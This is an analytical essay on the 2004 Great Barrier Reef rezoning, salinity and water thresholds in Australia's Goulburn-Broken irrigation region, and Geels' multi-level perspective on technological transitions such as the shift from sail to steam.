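The plan came out of the Representative Areas Program, which the authority began in 1998. *Navigating the transition to ecosystem-based management of the Great Barrier Reef, Australia* (Olsson, Folke and Hughes, 2008) traces the program to a growing awareness that the old zones missed many habitats, and to the severe coral bleaching of 1997–98. Corals bleach when overheated water makes them expel the algae that feed them, and they may die if the heat lasts.

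The authority first needed a map of what it had to protect. Panels of experts combined about 40 datasets and divided the park into 70 bioregions, 30 of reef and 40 of other seabed. Biologists had surveyed little of the seabed, so the panels inferred much of its life from depth and sediment. A later survey of 1,380 sites let researchers check this work. McCook and his co-authors report that at least 20% of each species group and habitat type lay in zones closed to trawling. This was a fairly easy test to pass, since the plan allows trawlers into only a third of the park.

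An independent committee of scientists then drew up 11 rules for placing the no-take zones. The plan had to close at least 20% of each bioregion, usually in three or four separate areas, so that damage to one would leave the others intact. Away from the coast, each area had to be at least 20 kilometers across to limit the effects of fishing at its edges, and no boundary could cut through a reef. The committee expected its rules to close 25% to 30% of the park in all and described them as minimums rather than ideal amounts.

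These rules let planners act without knowing where most species lived. Closing part of every habitat would probably protect part of most populations, including those of undiscovered species. Planners could do better for the few animals whose ranges they knew, but they did not always reach their targets. The experts recommended closing 50% of the most important habitat for dugongs, large plant-eating sea mammals, and the plan closed 42%.

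### Two rounds of public comment

The authority consulted the public twice. From May to August 2002, before it drafted any zones, it received 10,190 written submissions. It published a draft in June 2003 and received another 21,500, along with about 5,800 maps. Its staff also held around 1,000 meetings and information sessions in more than 90 places along the coast. Some large public meetings had drawn angry people who had heard false rumors about closures near their towns, so the staff preferred small sessions where nobody could dominate.

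Fishers used the consultation to change the plan. *Ensuring effective and transformative policy reform* (Day, 2020), a thesis by one of the authority's planners, cites a government review that counted more than 66 major changes made for commercial and recreational fishers. Some groups also had influence outside the formal process. Commercial fishers met the environment minister shortly before the plan went to cabinet and won further changes. Game fishers, some of whom had powerful friends, got large offshore zones where they could still troll for marlin. Day considers these zones ecologically disappointing but thinks they kept the plan from failing.

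Tourism on the reef earned about 36 times as much as commercial fishing. But John Tanzer, one of the authority's executive directors, told Day that commercial fishers had arguably had more political effect than the tourism industry on the size and boundaries of the zones.

### How the authority won support

Olsson, Folke and Hughes reviewed laws, reports and other records going back to 1975 and held 22 in-depth interviews with people involved in the rezoning. They found more people to interview by asking each person who else had been important. They identified five strategies: reorganizing the authority, linking science with policy, changing public perceptions, involving communities and gaining political support.

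A small, understaffed group began the rezoning. The authority's leaders then set up a forum of senior managers, formed four regional teams for the consultation and moved staff from other work. By the early 2000s almost the whole agency was involved, with no additional funding for the reorganization. The authority also brought scientists together in panels and workshops and encouraged them to think about the whole reef rather than their own study sites.

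Many Australians still thought of the reef as pristine. Practitioners admit in an account on OpenChannels, a website for ocean managers, that the authority at first failed to see that it had to explain the reef's problems. It later hired a communications specialist, who ran a campaign about the pressures on the reef, with television advertisements featuring well-known local people. The authority tracked opinion with polls and used the results to persuade politicians.

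The authority's chair, Virginia Chadwick, convinced the environment minister, David Kemp, that she could handle an emotional public debate. The plan had to spend 15 sitting days before parliament. Chadwick worked out that if it missed the Christmas recess, the 15 days would run into October or November 2004, in the middle of a federal election. Kemp submitted it in December 2003.

Queensland's government was a less reliable partner. It manages the islands and some coastal waters, so the two governments needed matching rules. Queensland's field staff helped with the first consultation, but the state withdrew them when fishers began to complain to local politicians. One of the state's senior advisers told Day that he had thought the plan would never succeed. Once the plan looked likely to pass, Queensland hurried to prepare matching zones for most of its coastal waters and declared them in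 November 2004.

These events fit the three-phase account fairly well, with years of preparation before a short window of opportunity, but the people who prepared the alternative worked inside the responsible agency rather than in a shadow network. Unlike Chile's fishers, they did not need a new law, because the 1975 act already allowed them to propose new zones.

The interviews are good evidence of what the authority did but weaker evidence of which steps were necessary, because Olsson and his co-authors studied one successful case, mostly from the agency's side. One of them, Terry Hughes, was a reef scientist in Queensland. Day also interviewed participants, including politicians and fishers' representatives, and drew on his own memories. He concluded that political support mattered most, although it depended on leadership, public involvement and science. He also concluded that science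 had less influence than many scientists and managers assume. The late changes for fishers support his view, since the scientific case for the zones had not changed.

### The cost to fishers

The government compensated commercial fishers, related businesses and communities that depended on fishing. The package had cost A$211 million by July 2009. Before the rezoning, the official estimate was that fisheries would lose catch worth about A$14 million a year, while the industry's estimates went as high as A$23 million. The package equaled about 15 years of losses on the official estimate, or about nine on the industry's highest. McCook and his co-authors warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because the package covered more than the lost catch. They also suggest that the government could have spent the money better if it had planned for compensation from the start.

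Supporters of the rezoning often compare its cost with the value of the whole reef, which is too generous to the rezoning. McCook and colleagues calculate that the package amounted to only 3.9% of one year's income from the reef, but most of that income came from tourism, and most tourists would presumably have come without the rezoning. A fairer calculation would count only the income that the new zones protect, which is much harder to estimate. It would also have to account for fishers who lose a favorite reef and gain little from tour operators' profits.

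According to eAtlas' *Twice the coral trout in Great Barrier Reef protected zones*, critics also questioned the integrity of eminent marine scientists, especially after McCook and his colleagues published their favorable review. Several of its authors worked for the authority, which was a good reason to want another assessment.

### More coral trout, but no more coral

Researchers have mostly judged the zones by comparing reefs closed to fishing with open ones. Their main measure is the number and size of coral trout, the predatory fish that line fishers chiefly seek. *Rapid increase in fish numbers follows creation of world's largest marine reserve network* (Russ, Cheal and colleagues, 2008) found significantly more coral trout on newly closed reefs within two years, across more than 1,000 kilometers. According to a *News & Views item* (2008) on the research, the team surveyed 46 closed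 and 46 open sites, and coral trout increased by 31% to 68% at the closed ones.

McCook and his co-authors had surveys of inshore reefs from before and after the change. On most of these reefs, the gap between closed and open reefs had opened because fish increased on the closed ones, with little decline on the open ones. This is evidence against the objection that fishing boats moved to the open reefs and depleted them, which would make the closed reefs look better by comparison.

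Emslie, Logan and colleagues (2015), in *Expectations and outcomes of reserve network performance following re-zoning*, studied a longer period and more kinds of life. Coral trout biomass, the total weight of the fish in a given area, was 82% higher on closed reefs than on open ones, and they too found no sign that displaced boats had depleted the open reefs. After a severe cyclone, coral trout biomass fell only on open reefs. But the cyclone destroyed similar amounts of coral on open and closed reefs, and the two did not differ consistently in coral cover, number of fish species or untargeted fish. Zoning explained less than 1% of the variation in fish and seabed communities.

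The 2010 review had reported better results for coral. In the middle of the continental shelf, outbreaks of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, were 3.75 times as frequent on reefs open to fishing as on closed ones, and more coral remained on the closed reefs afterwards. Those records came from the old zones, which included few closed reefs, and nobody knew how fishing might cause the outbreaks. The broader comparison by Emslie and colleagues is better evidence of how the new network affected coral in its first years.

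Limited enforcement probably reduced the protection that no-take zones gave sharks. In the north, gray reef sharks were up to 30 times as abundant on no-entry reefs as on reefs open to fishing, but their numbers in ordinary no-take zones were closer to those on open reefs. Poaching is a likely explanation, although this comparison also used zones from before the 2004 plan, and the data for no-entry reefs have limitations. The plan increased the highly protected area more than sevenfold while spending on enforcement rose by only about 32%, so spending per square kilometer of that area fell by around 80%.

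The zones explain only part of the coral trout's recovery. If a closed reef holds twice as many fish as an open one, closing 32% of the reef area instead of 21% raises the total by only about 9%, unless the extra fish also restock the open reefs with their young. The actual recovery seems to have been larger. Biomass across the whole reef fell from about 5 kilograms per 1,000 square meters in the early 1980s to between 1 and 2 by 1996, then returned to at least its earlier level after 2004. The government had tightened other fishing rules at around the same time, and Nenadovic and co-authors attribute the recovery to both these rules and the rezoning.

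### Weaker governance and warmer water

The authority lost influence soon after its success. A federal review in 2006 accepted that the plan had a sound scientific basis but recommended more ministerial control over any future rezoning, with the minister approving its process and principles in advance. The government also replaced a consultative committee that had a legal basis with an advisory one that did not. Several of the authority's officers, who were not neutral, told Day that politicians had approved the plan and then left the agency to take the blame.

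The reef's wider governing system is polycentric, which *Social Ecological Dynamics of Catchment Resilience* explains as consisting of formally independent units that take account of one another. Tiffany Morrison, one of Day's supervisors, found in 2017 that this system had kept its form while losing effectiveness. The park still has its authority, zones and agreements with Queensland, so anyone who counted only organizations and plans would miss the decline.

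Meanwhile, the water warmed. According to Xinhua's *Late monsoon gives Great Barrier Reef reprieve from coral bleaching* (2026), the reef had six mass bleaching events between 2016 and 2025, but such events were exceptionally rare before the 1990s. The Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS) surveyed 121 reefs between August 2025 and June 2026 for its *Annual Summary Report of Coral Reef Condition 2025/26* (2026). The table gives AIMS's estimates of hard coral cover, the share of the reef surface that living hard coral covers.

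| Region | 2025 | 2026 | Long-term average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 30.0% | 35.1% | 27.0% |
| Central | 28.6% | 31.6% | 20.0% |
| Southern | 26.9% | 26.4% | 29.3% |

These figures do not show a collapsed reef, since two of the three regions have more coral than their long-term average. A late monsoon also limited heat damage in 2026 by bringing cloud and cooler water. But averages hide how quickly the reef now changes. In Divernet's *Record falls in GBR hard-coral cover*, Mike Emslie, who leads the monitoring, says coral cover has swung between record lows and highs over the past 15 years. The 2024 bleaching mainly killed fast-growing *Acropora* corals. Most of the northern surveys were done before a category 5 cyclone crossed that region in March 2026, so the highest figure in the table may already be out of date.

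The official assessments are cautious too. The Outlook Report that the authority must produce every five years lists starfish and pollution by chemicals, sediment and nutrients among the threats to the reef's resilience, as *Stewardship Behaviour Among Residents of the Great Barrier Reef Region* notes. In July 2026, UNESCO's World Heritage Committee stopped short of listing the reef as "in danger" because of efforts to protect it, according to Country News' *Coral returns to Great Barrier Reef but risks remain* (2026).

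### Governance, fishery or reef?

The 2004 rezoning transformed how Australia protects the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. The park authority had previously protected selected reefs, section by section, but the rezoning protected a sample of every known habitat under a single plan. Olsson, Folke and Hughes reasonably call this a transformation of governance. But the same authority still manages the park under the same law, with much the same kinds of zones, so someone who defines the system by its institutions could call the change a very large adaptation.

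The fishery adapted, though for the fishers who left the business the change may have been a forced transformation. The others still catch coral trout for the same markets on the two thirds of the reef area that remain open. Unlike the snails in Chile's management areas, a fish that one boat leaves on an open reef is still available to the next.

The rezoning did not transform the reef system. The authority aimed to keep the existing ecosystem healthy rather than transform it, so the zones are a tool of adaptability. Fishing, which the zones restrict, also has little effect on the reef as a whole. It is fairly light there and takes a few predators with varied diets, so ending it leaves most of the food web unchanged. Harvesting had a much stronger effect on Chile's rocky shores.

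Heat is a more powerful variable, and it comes from a larger scale than the park, so a zoning plan cannot control it. Local protection might still help coral grow back, but its value depends on how much time the coral has between bleaching events. Suppose that each event kills a third of a reef's coral, and that the survivors regain 2 percentage points of cover a year, up to a maximum of 30%. If bleaching comes every ten years, cover drops from 30% to 20% and recovers in five. If it comes every two years, cover eventually swings between 8% and 12%. If better local conditions sped up regrowth by a quarter, this range would rise only to between 10% and 15%. Actual bleaching is patchier and varies in strength, which is one reason the reef has done better than this example.

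Local action could still affect how much heat the reef can take. *Operationalizing resilience for adaptive coral reef management under global environmental change* warns that dirty water near the coast suppresses plant-eating fish and may lower the threshold for a regime shift. Fishing zones do not reduce this pollution, much of which comes from farmland outside the park. The flow of sediment from that land into the sea has increased five- to tenfold since about 1870. Repairing the damage afterwards is not a realistic substitute either, since *A triage framework for managing novel, hybrid, and designed marine ecosystems* says that restoration along some 2,000 kilometers of reef may be practically impossible.

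## Did the Goulburn-Broken irrigation region need to transform?

The Goulburn-Broken catchment in southeastern Australia is a useful test of whether experts can tell when adaptation is no longer enough. It covers 2.1 million hectares of Victoria and had about 190,000 people in 2009. It produced around a quarter of the state's export earnings, mainly from irrigated dairy farms, orchards and the factories that process their milk and fruit. In *Resilience, Adaptability, and Transformability in the Goulburn-Broken Catchment, Australia*, Walker, Abel and colleagues (2009) concluded that the region needed to transform. It has remained an irrigation region, and events since 2009 show which of their reasons have held up.

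### How clearing the trees brought up salt

Before European settlement, deep-rooted trees used much of the rain that soaked into the ground, and the water table lay roughly 20 to 50 meters down. Settlers replaced most of the trees with crops and pasture, whose shallow roots let more water through, and irrigation added more. The groundwater rose and dissolved salt stored in the soil. Once the water table is within about 2 meters of the surface, the soil draws water upward like a wick. The water evaporates and leaves its salt among the plants' roots.

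In *Loss of Resilience, Crisis, and Institutional Change*, Anderies, Ryan and Walker modeled this process in the middle and lower catchment. Their model has two regimes: one where the water table stays well below ground because plants and streams remove as much water as the rain adds, and one where it sits at the surface. A feedback drives the water table towards the surface, because salt weakens the plants, which then take up less water, and the water table rises faster.

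In the model, the safe regime disappears once settlers have cleared about 18% of the middle catchment and 22% of the lower. Trees therefore have to cover roughly 80% of the land to hold the water table down without pumping. According to the model, settlers passed this point only about 12 years after widespread clearing began around 1860. Nobody could have seen this at the time, because groundwater responds so slowly that the water table can take more than a century to reach its new level.

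Recovery takes more trees than prevention, partly because tree roots work badly in waterlogged soil. Anderies and colleagues illustrate this hysteresis by modelling what would have happened if people had stopped clearing early and let the trees grow back. If they had stopped in 1912, the water table in the lower catchment would never have reached the surface. If they had stopped in 1914, tree cover would have returned to the safe range by about 2030, but the water table would still have reached the surface some 30 years later. Two years would not make such a difference in a real catchment, but the example shows that regrowth can seem to be working and still be too late.

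### Built for drought, then hit by rain

The region's defenses against drought made it more vulnerable to wet weather. Local trusts started irrigating in the 1870s but soon failed, partly because of severe droughts. The state then took control of the rivers and tied water rights to land. During the dry decades between 1900 and 1950, irrigators lobbied for more dams, and storage capacity grew by 700%. Water was so cheap that farmers had little reason to save it.

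The next 25 years were exceptionally wet. In 1973–74, heavy rain brought the water table to within 2 meters of the surface across more than a third of the irrigation region, cutting dairy production and badly damaging orchards. Investigators later found that more than half the region, 274,000 hectares, was at risk. In the model, the water table would have reached the surface by 1984 even without the wet periods, so the rain brought the crisis forward by 11 years but was not its underlying cause.

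Farmers, local leaders and governments responded by investing about A$500 million in managing the water table while farming continued. Anderies and colleagues object that the community asked how to keep irrigated dairying going, but not whether dairying was still a sensible use of the land. But by then, replanting enough trees would have meant giving up most of the farmland. Native vegetation covered less than 15% of the middle catchment and 2% of the lower.

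The remaining option was pumping. In the model, pumping 250 gigaliters a year (a gigaliter is a billion liters) from the lower catchment keeps the water table there below the surface if pumping starts when it is 7 meters down. Starting when it is 3 meters down requires about 420 gigaliters a year. The actual rate was about 100 gigaliters a year. Replanting 30% of the lower catchment would almost halve the pumping needed, but only after about 30 years. The soil allows pumping in just 30% to 40% of the catchment, and the salty water must be disposed of. Downstream users object if too much of it enters the River Murray.

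Simply giving up irrigation could make matters worse. Where the water table is already high, irrigation flushes salt down through the soil. Without it, salt builds up near the surface and can make the land almost useless.

### Ten thresholds

Walker and his co-authors extended the analysis from salt to the whole region. They identified ten variables with thresholds that, if crossed, could change how the region works, and rated how sure they were that each threshold exists.

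| Variable | Estimated threshold | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tree cover needed to control the water table | About 80% of the middle catchment | Known |
| Depth of the water table | About 2 meters | Known |
| Soil acidity | About pH 5.0 | Known |
| Nutrients in rivers and lakes | Critical load not known | Known |
| Native vegetation needed by wildlife | About 30% cover | Strongly suspected |
| River flows | Not known | Strongly suspected |
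| Farm income relative to debt | Not known | Strongly suspected |
| State of the irrigation channels and pumps | Not known | Strongly suspected |
| Balance between commercial and environmental values | Not known | Strongly suspected |
| Presence of food-processing industries | Loss of enough local produce to supply them | Possible |

Crossing one threshold can make the region either more likely or less likely to cross others. If salty water reaches the roots, farm incomes fall and debts become harder to pay. If enough farms then fail, the factories run short of fresh milk and fruit and may leave. Walker and colleagues cite an economic model in which each job in dairy processing supports four more elsewhere in the region. But if voters come to care more about rivers and native vegetation, governments may restore enough of both to make the region less likely to cross several other thresholds.

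The number of thresholds is a poor measure of how much danger the region was in. The team could quantify only four of them, so nobody could say how close the region was to most of the others. The team also accepts that the economic thresholds differ from the one for salt. A debt that ruins a farm when milk is cheap may be manageable when the price recovers, whereas the water table shows hysteresis.

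### Conditions for staying and for leaving

According to the 2009 assessment, the region could stay in its current regime only if seven conditions held:

1. A drier climate, pumping, replanting or some mix of these keeps the water table low enough.
2. There is enough water for irrigation.
3. Investment in the channels reduces leaks.
4. The processing industries stay.
5. Demand for farm produce remains strong.
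6. The region keeps its native species.
7. Rivers get enough water to keep working as ecosystems.

The first two conditions conflict, because dry weather lowers the water table but also leaves less water for irrigation. The regional planning body, the Goulburn Broken Catchment Management Authority, could do little about most of the seven conditions, because governments controlled land use, water allocations and most of the money, and company boards decided where to put factories.

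Walker and colleagues also listed what the region would need to leave its current regime. People would need clear evidence that the regime could not last and, for a regime shift, that a better one existed. Enough influential people would have to accept this. The region would need leadership, trust and a way to negotiate its future. They suggested starting with the outcomes nobody wanted, since agreeing on an ideal one would be harder. Governments would have to stop funding measures that sustain the current regime, such as drought relief, and be able to change property rights. They would also have to compensate or retrain people who lost out and invest in skills and technology.

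The paper's abstract recommends that the region seriously consider transformation, but the paper ends by stating that "transformation of the catchment is needed". The evidence better supports the abstract's more cautious recommendation. The paper shows that the region was fragile and that its managers lacked the power to protect it. It does not estimate how likely the seven conditions were to fail, or describe an economy that could replace irrigated farming. It mentions tourism only as something that might reduce the reliance on agriculture, and much of that tourism depended on the same water as farming.

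### What happened to the salt

The second water-table crisis has not happened. Local managers had been more optimistic than the researchers. The catchment authority judged that the irrigation area's resilience to salt and rising water tables had improved from low to satisfactory between 1990 and 2007, mainly because farmers used water more efficiently. Walker and colleagues thought the drought was also partly responsible.

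Recent official evidence favors the managers. DEECA's *Victoria’s Comprehensive Report 2025* (2025), from the state's environment department, shows that the Goulburn-Broken had used 6.0 of the 8.9 units of salinity allocated to it for salt it adds to the River Murray, so it still had some room to dispose of salty water. State and regional agencies also reviewed the irrigation area's entry in the salt accounts. They judged the physical risk to be low and attributed the large recorded impact to cautious modeling assumptions.

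This evidence has limits. The accounts measure the effect on the river, which is only an indirect guide to the soil under the farms. The agencies that judged the risk low also help manage it, and they chose a simple review over expensive new modeling. Even so, a region in the middle of a salt crisis would probably not get such a simple review.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from management rather than the weather. Rainfall since 2006 has been about 15% below the long-term average. The public pumps still run according to monthly groundwater readings, and Country News' *Groundwater levels dropping in dry conditions* includes a warning against complacency when dry weather lowers the water table. After major floods in northern Victoria in October 2022, DEECA found somewhat more salt at some river monitoring sites across the state, but most sites remained below their benchmark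 levels. That is encouraging, though one flood is an easier test than the wet quarter-century before the 1970s crisis. In the model, only a sustained run of wet years raises the water table much.

### What happened to the water

Water shortage proved to be the more immediate problem. During the Millennium Drought (1997 to 2010), irrigators across the Murray-Darling Basin cut their water use by 67%, but the value of what they produced fell by only 14%. Each liter supported about 2.6 times as much output by value. This showed striking adaptability, although the figures cover the whole basin and measure sales rather than profits, so they may not reflect farms that failed or went deeper into debt.

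Water trading was one of the main reasons. Governments had separated water rights from land, which let farmers sell water without selling their farms. Fruit trees in the Goulburn-Broken need about 105 gigaliters a year to stay alive. Dairy farmers can use about 1,120 gigaliters in a good year, but in a drought they get by on about 240 by buying hay instead of growing feed. They pay for the hay by selling water to the orchards. This works only as long as other regions have hay to sell, and in a widespread drought they may not.

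The factories adapted as well. After SPC Ardmona, a fruit processor, nearly closed in 2014, growers moved further into fresh fruit. Dairy companies began to bring in milk from elsewhere and make other products, such as juice and peanut butter. A local milk shortage is now less likely to close a factory, but a factory can also survive while the farms around it disappear.

Meanwhile, governments were trying to return water to the rivers. The Murray-Darling Basin Plan of 2012 limited how much water people could take, with a target cut of 344 gigaliters a year for the Goulburn-Broken. The federal government bought water rights from willing irrigators until 2015, then relied on paying for more efficient irrigation. The largest local scheme cost A$2 billion, and its managers claimed it saved 429 gigaliters.

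By reducing leakage, the efficiency schemes helped to keep the water table down, which was one of the seven conditions. But some of the water that used to leak had returned to rivers, so the real savings were smaller than they looked. Irrigators who took part kept or increased their demand for water and became more willing to buy it on the temporary market. The subsidies therefore eased the salt problem but made the region more dependent on water that was becoming scarcer.

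In interviews in the early 2020s, about 20 leading farmers, processors, officials and conservation managers mostly proposed extending what the region was already doing. Several considered the efficiency schemes good adaptation. Others thought the money for them should have helped the region move away from irrigation, and some thought dairying was already near its limit. The interviewees knew the region in detail, but they were few, and many had a stake in the industries they described.

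The main worry was that some farms closing would cause others to close. Suppose that a network of channels costs $1 million a year to run, and that 60 dairy farms and 40 orchards share the bill equally. Each pays $10,000. If half the dairy farms close, each remaining farm pays about $14,300. If all the dairy farms close, each orchard pays $25,000 and has also lost the neighbors who sold it water in droughts.

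The river may be closer to a threshold than the farms are. Growers of almonds and other nuts downstream can outbid local farmers for water, which then has to travel down the Goulburn in summer. Between 2016 and 2020, summer and autumn flows in the lower river were two to three times the recommended rate, which eroded the banks and damaged fish habitat. But the floodplain gets too little water. Managers could flood about 12,000 hectares of it by letting the river overflow, but the state will not flood private land without the owners' agreement.

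### Planning when no one is in charge

Nobody would have had the authority to carry out the 2009 advice even if everyone had accepted it. Abel and colleagues describe a basin divided among four states and a territory, with 21 regional planning bodies that have no power over land or water use. Irrigators own their water rights, and protesters burned copies of a draft Basin Plan. Regional bodies that depart from government policy can lose their funding. Walker, Abel and colleagues report in *General Resilience* that a workshop that included staff from the Goulburn-Broken authority reached a similar view. The participants complained that separate departments wrote contradictory water rules and that policy changed with each election.

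Abel and colleagues think people can still prepare for a transformation in such conditions. They want irrigators, Indigenous peoples, conservationists and other groups each to develop their own adaptation pathway, and to negotiate where these conflict. Seven criteria help them decide what to do first:

- whether an action is feasible under current rules, values and knowledge
- whether it prepares the way for other actions
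- how likely it is to keep the system from crossing an unwanted threshold
- how well it would cope with many different shocks
- whether it keeps future options open
- how long it takes to have an effect
- who gains and who loses

An old irrigation channel shows how an option can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Rebuilding the channel is feasible because governments already pay for such work and farmers want it, but it does badly on future options because it commits the remaining farmers to decades of running costs. Closing the channel would be unacceptable while many farms still use it. Planning for its closure scores better. Officials could identify the least-used channels now, work out compensation, and agree to start closure talks when the number of users falls below a certain level. Abel and colleagues prefer such triggers to fixed dates. They also argue that money already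 spent is no reason to keep a channel open, though they admit politicians will find this principle hard to apply.

The criteria have no fixed weights, so groups that disagree about the region's future can also disagree about what to do first. The criteria also do not remove the imbalance of power between, for example, an irrigation company and a small conservation group. They are most useful for revealing choices that people would otherwise overlook, such as the long-term commitment involved in building a new channel.

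### The region up to 2026

Irrigation still dominates the area. According to DEECA, the wider irrigation district, which extends beyond the catchment, had about 843,000 hectares of irrigation development in 2021–22, slightly more than in 2016. Farmers there used 932 gigaliters of water that season, compared with 513 in the very dry season of 2019–20. These figures do not measure whether the farms were profitable. A regional plan launched in August 2024 and running to 2050 aims for a resilient community, prosperous farms, secure water, native wildlife and good drainage. These aims are closer to adapting the present system than to replacing it.

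Water policy has become less favorable to irrigators. A 2023 federal law removed the cap on buybacks, and the federal government began buying water rights again despite Victoria's opposition. The Murray-Darling Basin Authority was due to review the whole Basin Plan in 2026. Local dairy leaders fear that losing more water will start the chain of closures. Research on earlier sales found little or no harm to the incomes of farmers who sold, since many used the money to pay off debt or invest in their farms, but farmers who keep irrigating may face higher water prices and a larger share of the channel costs.

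### Wrong, early, or a harder change postponed?

The warning about salt was too strong. Anderies and his co-authors thought drastic action might be needed to keep the water table from reaching the surface, but the region has avoided that outcome with pumps, better irrigation and less rain. They said the danger would be greatest if wetter conditions returned, and such conditions have not lasted long enough to test the model properly. But the 2009 paper itself listed a drier climate and continued pumping among the ways to keep the current regime, and it gave no good reason to expect both to fail.

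The argument that the warning was merely early depends on water supply. The researchers foresaw that a drier climate could threaten irrigation, and inflows to the basin have fallen by almost 40% since 2000. If dairying collapses in the 2030s, they will look farsighted. However, they did not say when, or at what level of water supply, irrigation would stop being viable, so their prediction can be called early for as long as the region survives. The drought also showed that farmers could cope with far less water than usual, at least for some years.

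There is better, though not conclusive, evidence that adaptation has made later change harder. Public money has gone into channels that need enough users to pay for them, and dairy farmers have come to rely on feed from other regions, both of which are signs of lock-in. But some adaptations have made later change easier. Water trading lets farmers leave irrigation with money in hand, and factories that can use milk from elsewhere are less exposed to a bad local season. To show that adaptation made things worse overall, researchers would need to compare the region with a similar one that began to move away from irrigation earlier, and nobody has done so.

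Acting on the advice in 2009 would also have been risky. Governments would have started to dismantle a large export industry, partly because of a salt threat that later receded, with no tested replacement for the jobs. The region had better reason to make cheaper preparations, such as identifying which channels to close first and helping farmers try crops that need less water. These would have been worthwhile whether the following decades were wet or dry.

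## How does research on technological transitions explain the same kind of change?

Researchers who study technology ask how societies replace one way of meeting a need, such as transport or energy supply, with another. Their most widely used answer is the multi-level perspective, which explains transitions by how developments at three levels come together. Geels (2001) set it out in a conference paper, *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes*, and the journal version followed in 2002.

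### Niches, sociotechnical regimes and surroundings

A niche is a protected space in which people can develop an alternative before it is good enough for the ordinary market. The protection may come from a subsidy or from a few customers with unusual needs. For example, rich people bought the first gasoline cars for fun, to race them or tour the countryside.

A sociotechnical regime consists of the established technologies, rules and practices that serve a social function. For cars, it includes fuel stations, repair shops, traffic law, insurance and drivers' habits. These fit together, so an alternative that suits some of them will clash with others. Firms have also sunk money into their plants, and engineers tend to look for improvements in familiar directions. The result is lock-in, where self-reinforcing feedbacks make it very hard to leave a course of development.

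The third level is the sociotechnical landscape, the wider surroundings that nobody in the niche or the sociotechnical regime can change in the short run. It includes slow trends, such as urbanization, and shocks, such as wars and jumps in the oil price. It is unrelated to the stability landscape of resilience theory. Resilience researchers would mostly describe events in the sociotechnical landscape as disturbances or as influences from a larger scale.

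Outside pressure can weaken a sociotechnical regime and create an opportunity for a niche alternative. If nobody has developed such an alternative far enough, the opportunity may pass.

### Four pathways

Critics objected that early versions of the theory treated every transition as a bottom-up process in which outsiders displace the established technology. In *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, Geels and Schot (2007) responded by distinguishing four pathways. The pathway depends on how strong and sudden the outside pressure is, whether an alternative is ready when that pressure arrives, and whether the alternative competes with the established technology or can be added to it.

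| Pathway | Conditions | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Moderate pressure, no alternative ready | Established organizations change course and survive | Dutch cities replace cesspools with sewers |
| Technological substitution | Strong pressure, a competing alternative ready | Newcomers displace established firms | British shipping moves from sail to steam |
| De-alignment and re-alignment | Large, sudden pressure from several directions, no alternative ready | Established firms lose faith, and several alternatives compete until one wins | Americans replace horse-drawn carriages with cars |
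| Reconfiguration | Alternatives that can be added to the existing system | Firms adopt them to solve small problems, and the additions eventually change the system's structure | American factories adopt mass production |

Transition researchers use "transformation" in a special sense. In Dutch cities, doctors had linked filth to disease by the 1850s, but the authorities did little until a hygiene movement and a wider electorate pressed them to act. The Hague built sewers in 1893. The same city governments stayed in charge throughout, so resilience researchers might well call this change adaptation.

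Geels and Schot consider an alternative ready when its design has settled, powerful backers have joined, its price and performance are improving, and it has more than about 5% of the market. They describe the pathways as ideal types and admit that some of their examples mix pathways. If pressure builds slowly, as it may with climate change, they expect transformation first, then reconfiguration. If those aren't enough, substitution or de-alignment may follow.

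### From sail to steam

In the early 1800s, ocean shipping was slow and unpredictable. A letter between London and America took about two months each way, so merchants responded to price changes using old news. Steam engines were too weak and burned too much coal for long voyages. People therefore first used steamboats on rivers and canals, and as tugs to pull sailing ships in and out of port.

From 1838 the British government paid steamship companies to carry mail across the oceans. In this niche, shipbuilders could work on propulsion, engines and hulls. Paddle wheels lost contact with the water in high waves, but the screw propellers that replaced them shook wooden hulls apart. Heavier engines used coal more efficiently but bent wooden hulls. Iron hulls could withstand both, but builders first had to learn how to keep iron ships upright and correct their compasses. By the early 1860s they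 were combining iron hulls, screws and more efficient engines.

Meanwhile, famine in Ireland and the revolutions of 1848 had set off mass emigration from Europe. At first, most emigrants took cheap sailing ships, but steamers carried 45% of them in 1863 and 81% in 1866. The Suez Canal opened in 1869 on a route with too little reliable wind for sailing ships. Steam's share of British registered tonnage rose from 16.6% that year to 31.3% in 1874, and passed half in 1883.

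Owners of sailing ships competed with steamships by using larger iron hulls, more masts and machinery that cut the crew by about 70%. They also moved into bulk cargoes such as wheat and fertilizer, for which low cost mattered more than speed. Geels attributes part of steam's success to market growth. The tonnage of goods shipped by sea increased sevenfold between 1840 and 1887, so steam could expand for years without taking much trade from sail.

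Geels and Schot classify the shift from sail to steam as technological substitution, but the timing fits only loosely. When emigration surged in the late 1840s, steam did not yet meet their criteria for readiness, since its design had not settled and steamers made up only 4.7% of British tonnage in 1850. Steam matured while the pressure from emigration was already building. Early tugs and mail steamers also helped sailing ships do their job, which is closer to reconfiguration.

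### The same ships as variables, feedbacks and thresholds

Resilience researchers could instead describe this history using state variables and controlling variables. The state variables would include the tonnage of sailing ships and steamers and the number of coaling stations. The main controlling variable would be the coal an engine burns to do a given amount of work.

Suppose a steamer can carry 2,000 tons of coal and cargo together, and its 500-horsepower engine burns 4.5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, as some did in the 1850s. At 9 miles an hour, a voyage of 9,000 miles takes 1,000 hours and about 1,000 tons of coal, which leaves only half the ship's capacity for cargo. An engine that burns half as much coal needs 500 tons, and if the ship can refuel halfway, it has to carry only 250 tons at a time.

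Coaling stations also create a feedback, because they become cheaper per voyage as more steamers use them. Suppose that a voyage costs £1,000 by sail. By steam it costs £800, plus an equal share of the £10,000 a year needed to run the stations on the route. Each steam voyage then costs £1,300 if there are 20 a year and £900 if there are 100, and the threshold above which steam is cheaper than sail is 50. If better engines reduce the basic cost from £800 to £600, the threshold drops to 25. Steam is then cheaper on a route with 30 steam voyages a year, so the route shifts towards steam although its traffic has not changed.

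This example also has hysteresis. On a route with 30 steam voyages a year, steam starts to win only when its basic cost falls below about £667. Once traffic has grown to 100 voyages, steam stays ahead until that cost rises above £900.

The historical evidence supports parts of this description. Geels reports that a shortage of sites for coaling stations delayed steamship services to Australasia. He also cites estimates that steam became competitive on routes of about 500 miles in 1855, 5,000 miles in 1875, and the 13,500 miles to San Francisco in 1895. If each route crossed its threshold at a different time, the national fleet would change gradually, as it did. But the fleet would also have changed gradually if there were no thresholds and steam simply became cheaper. Because engines kept improving, we cannot tell from the historical evidence whether the change would have reversed at a different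 point.

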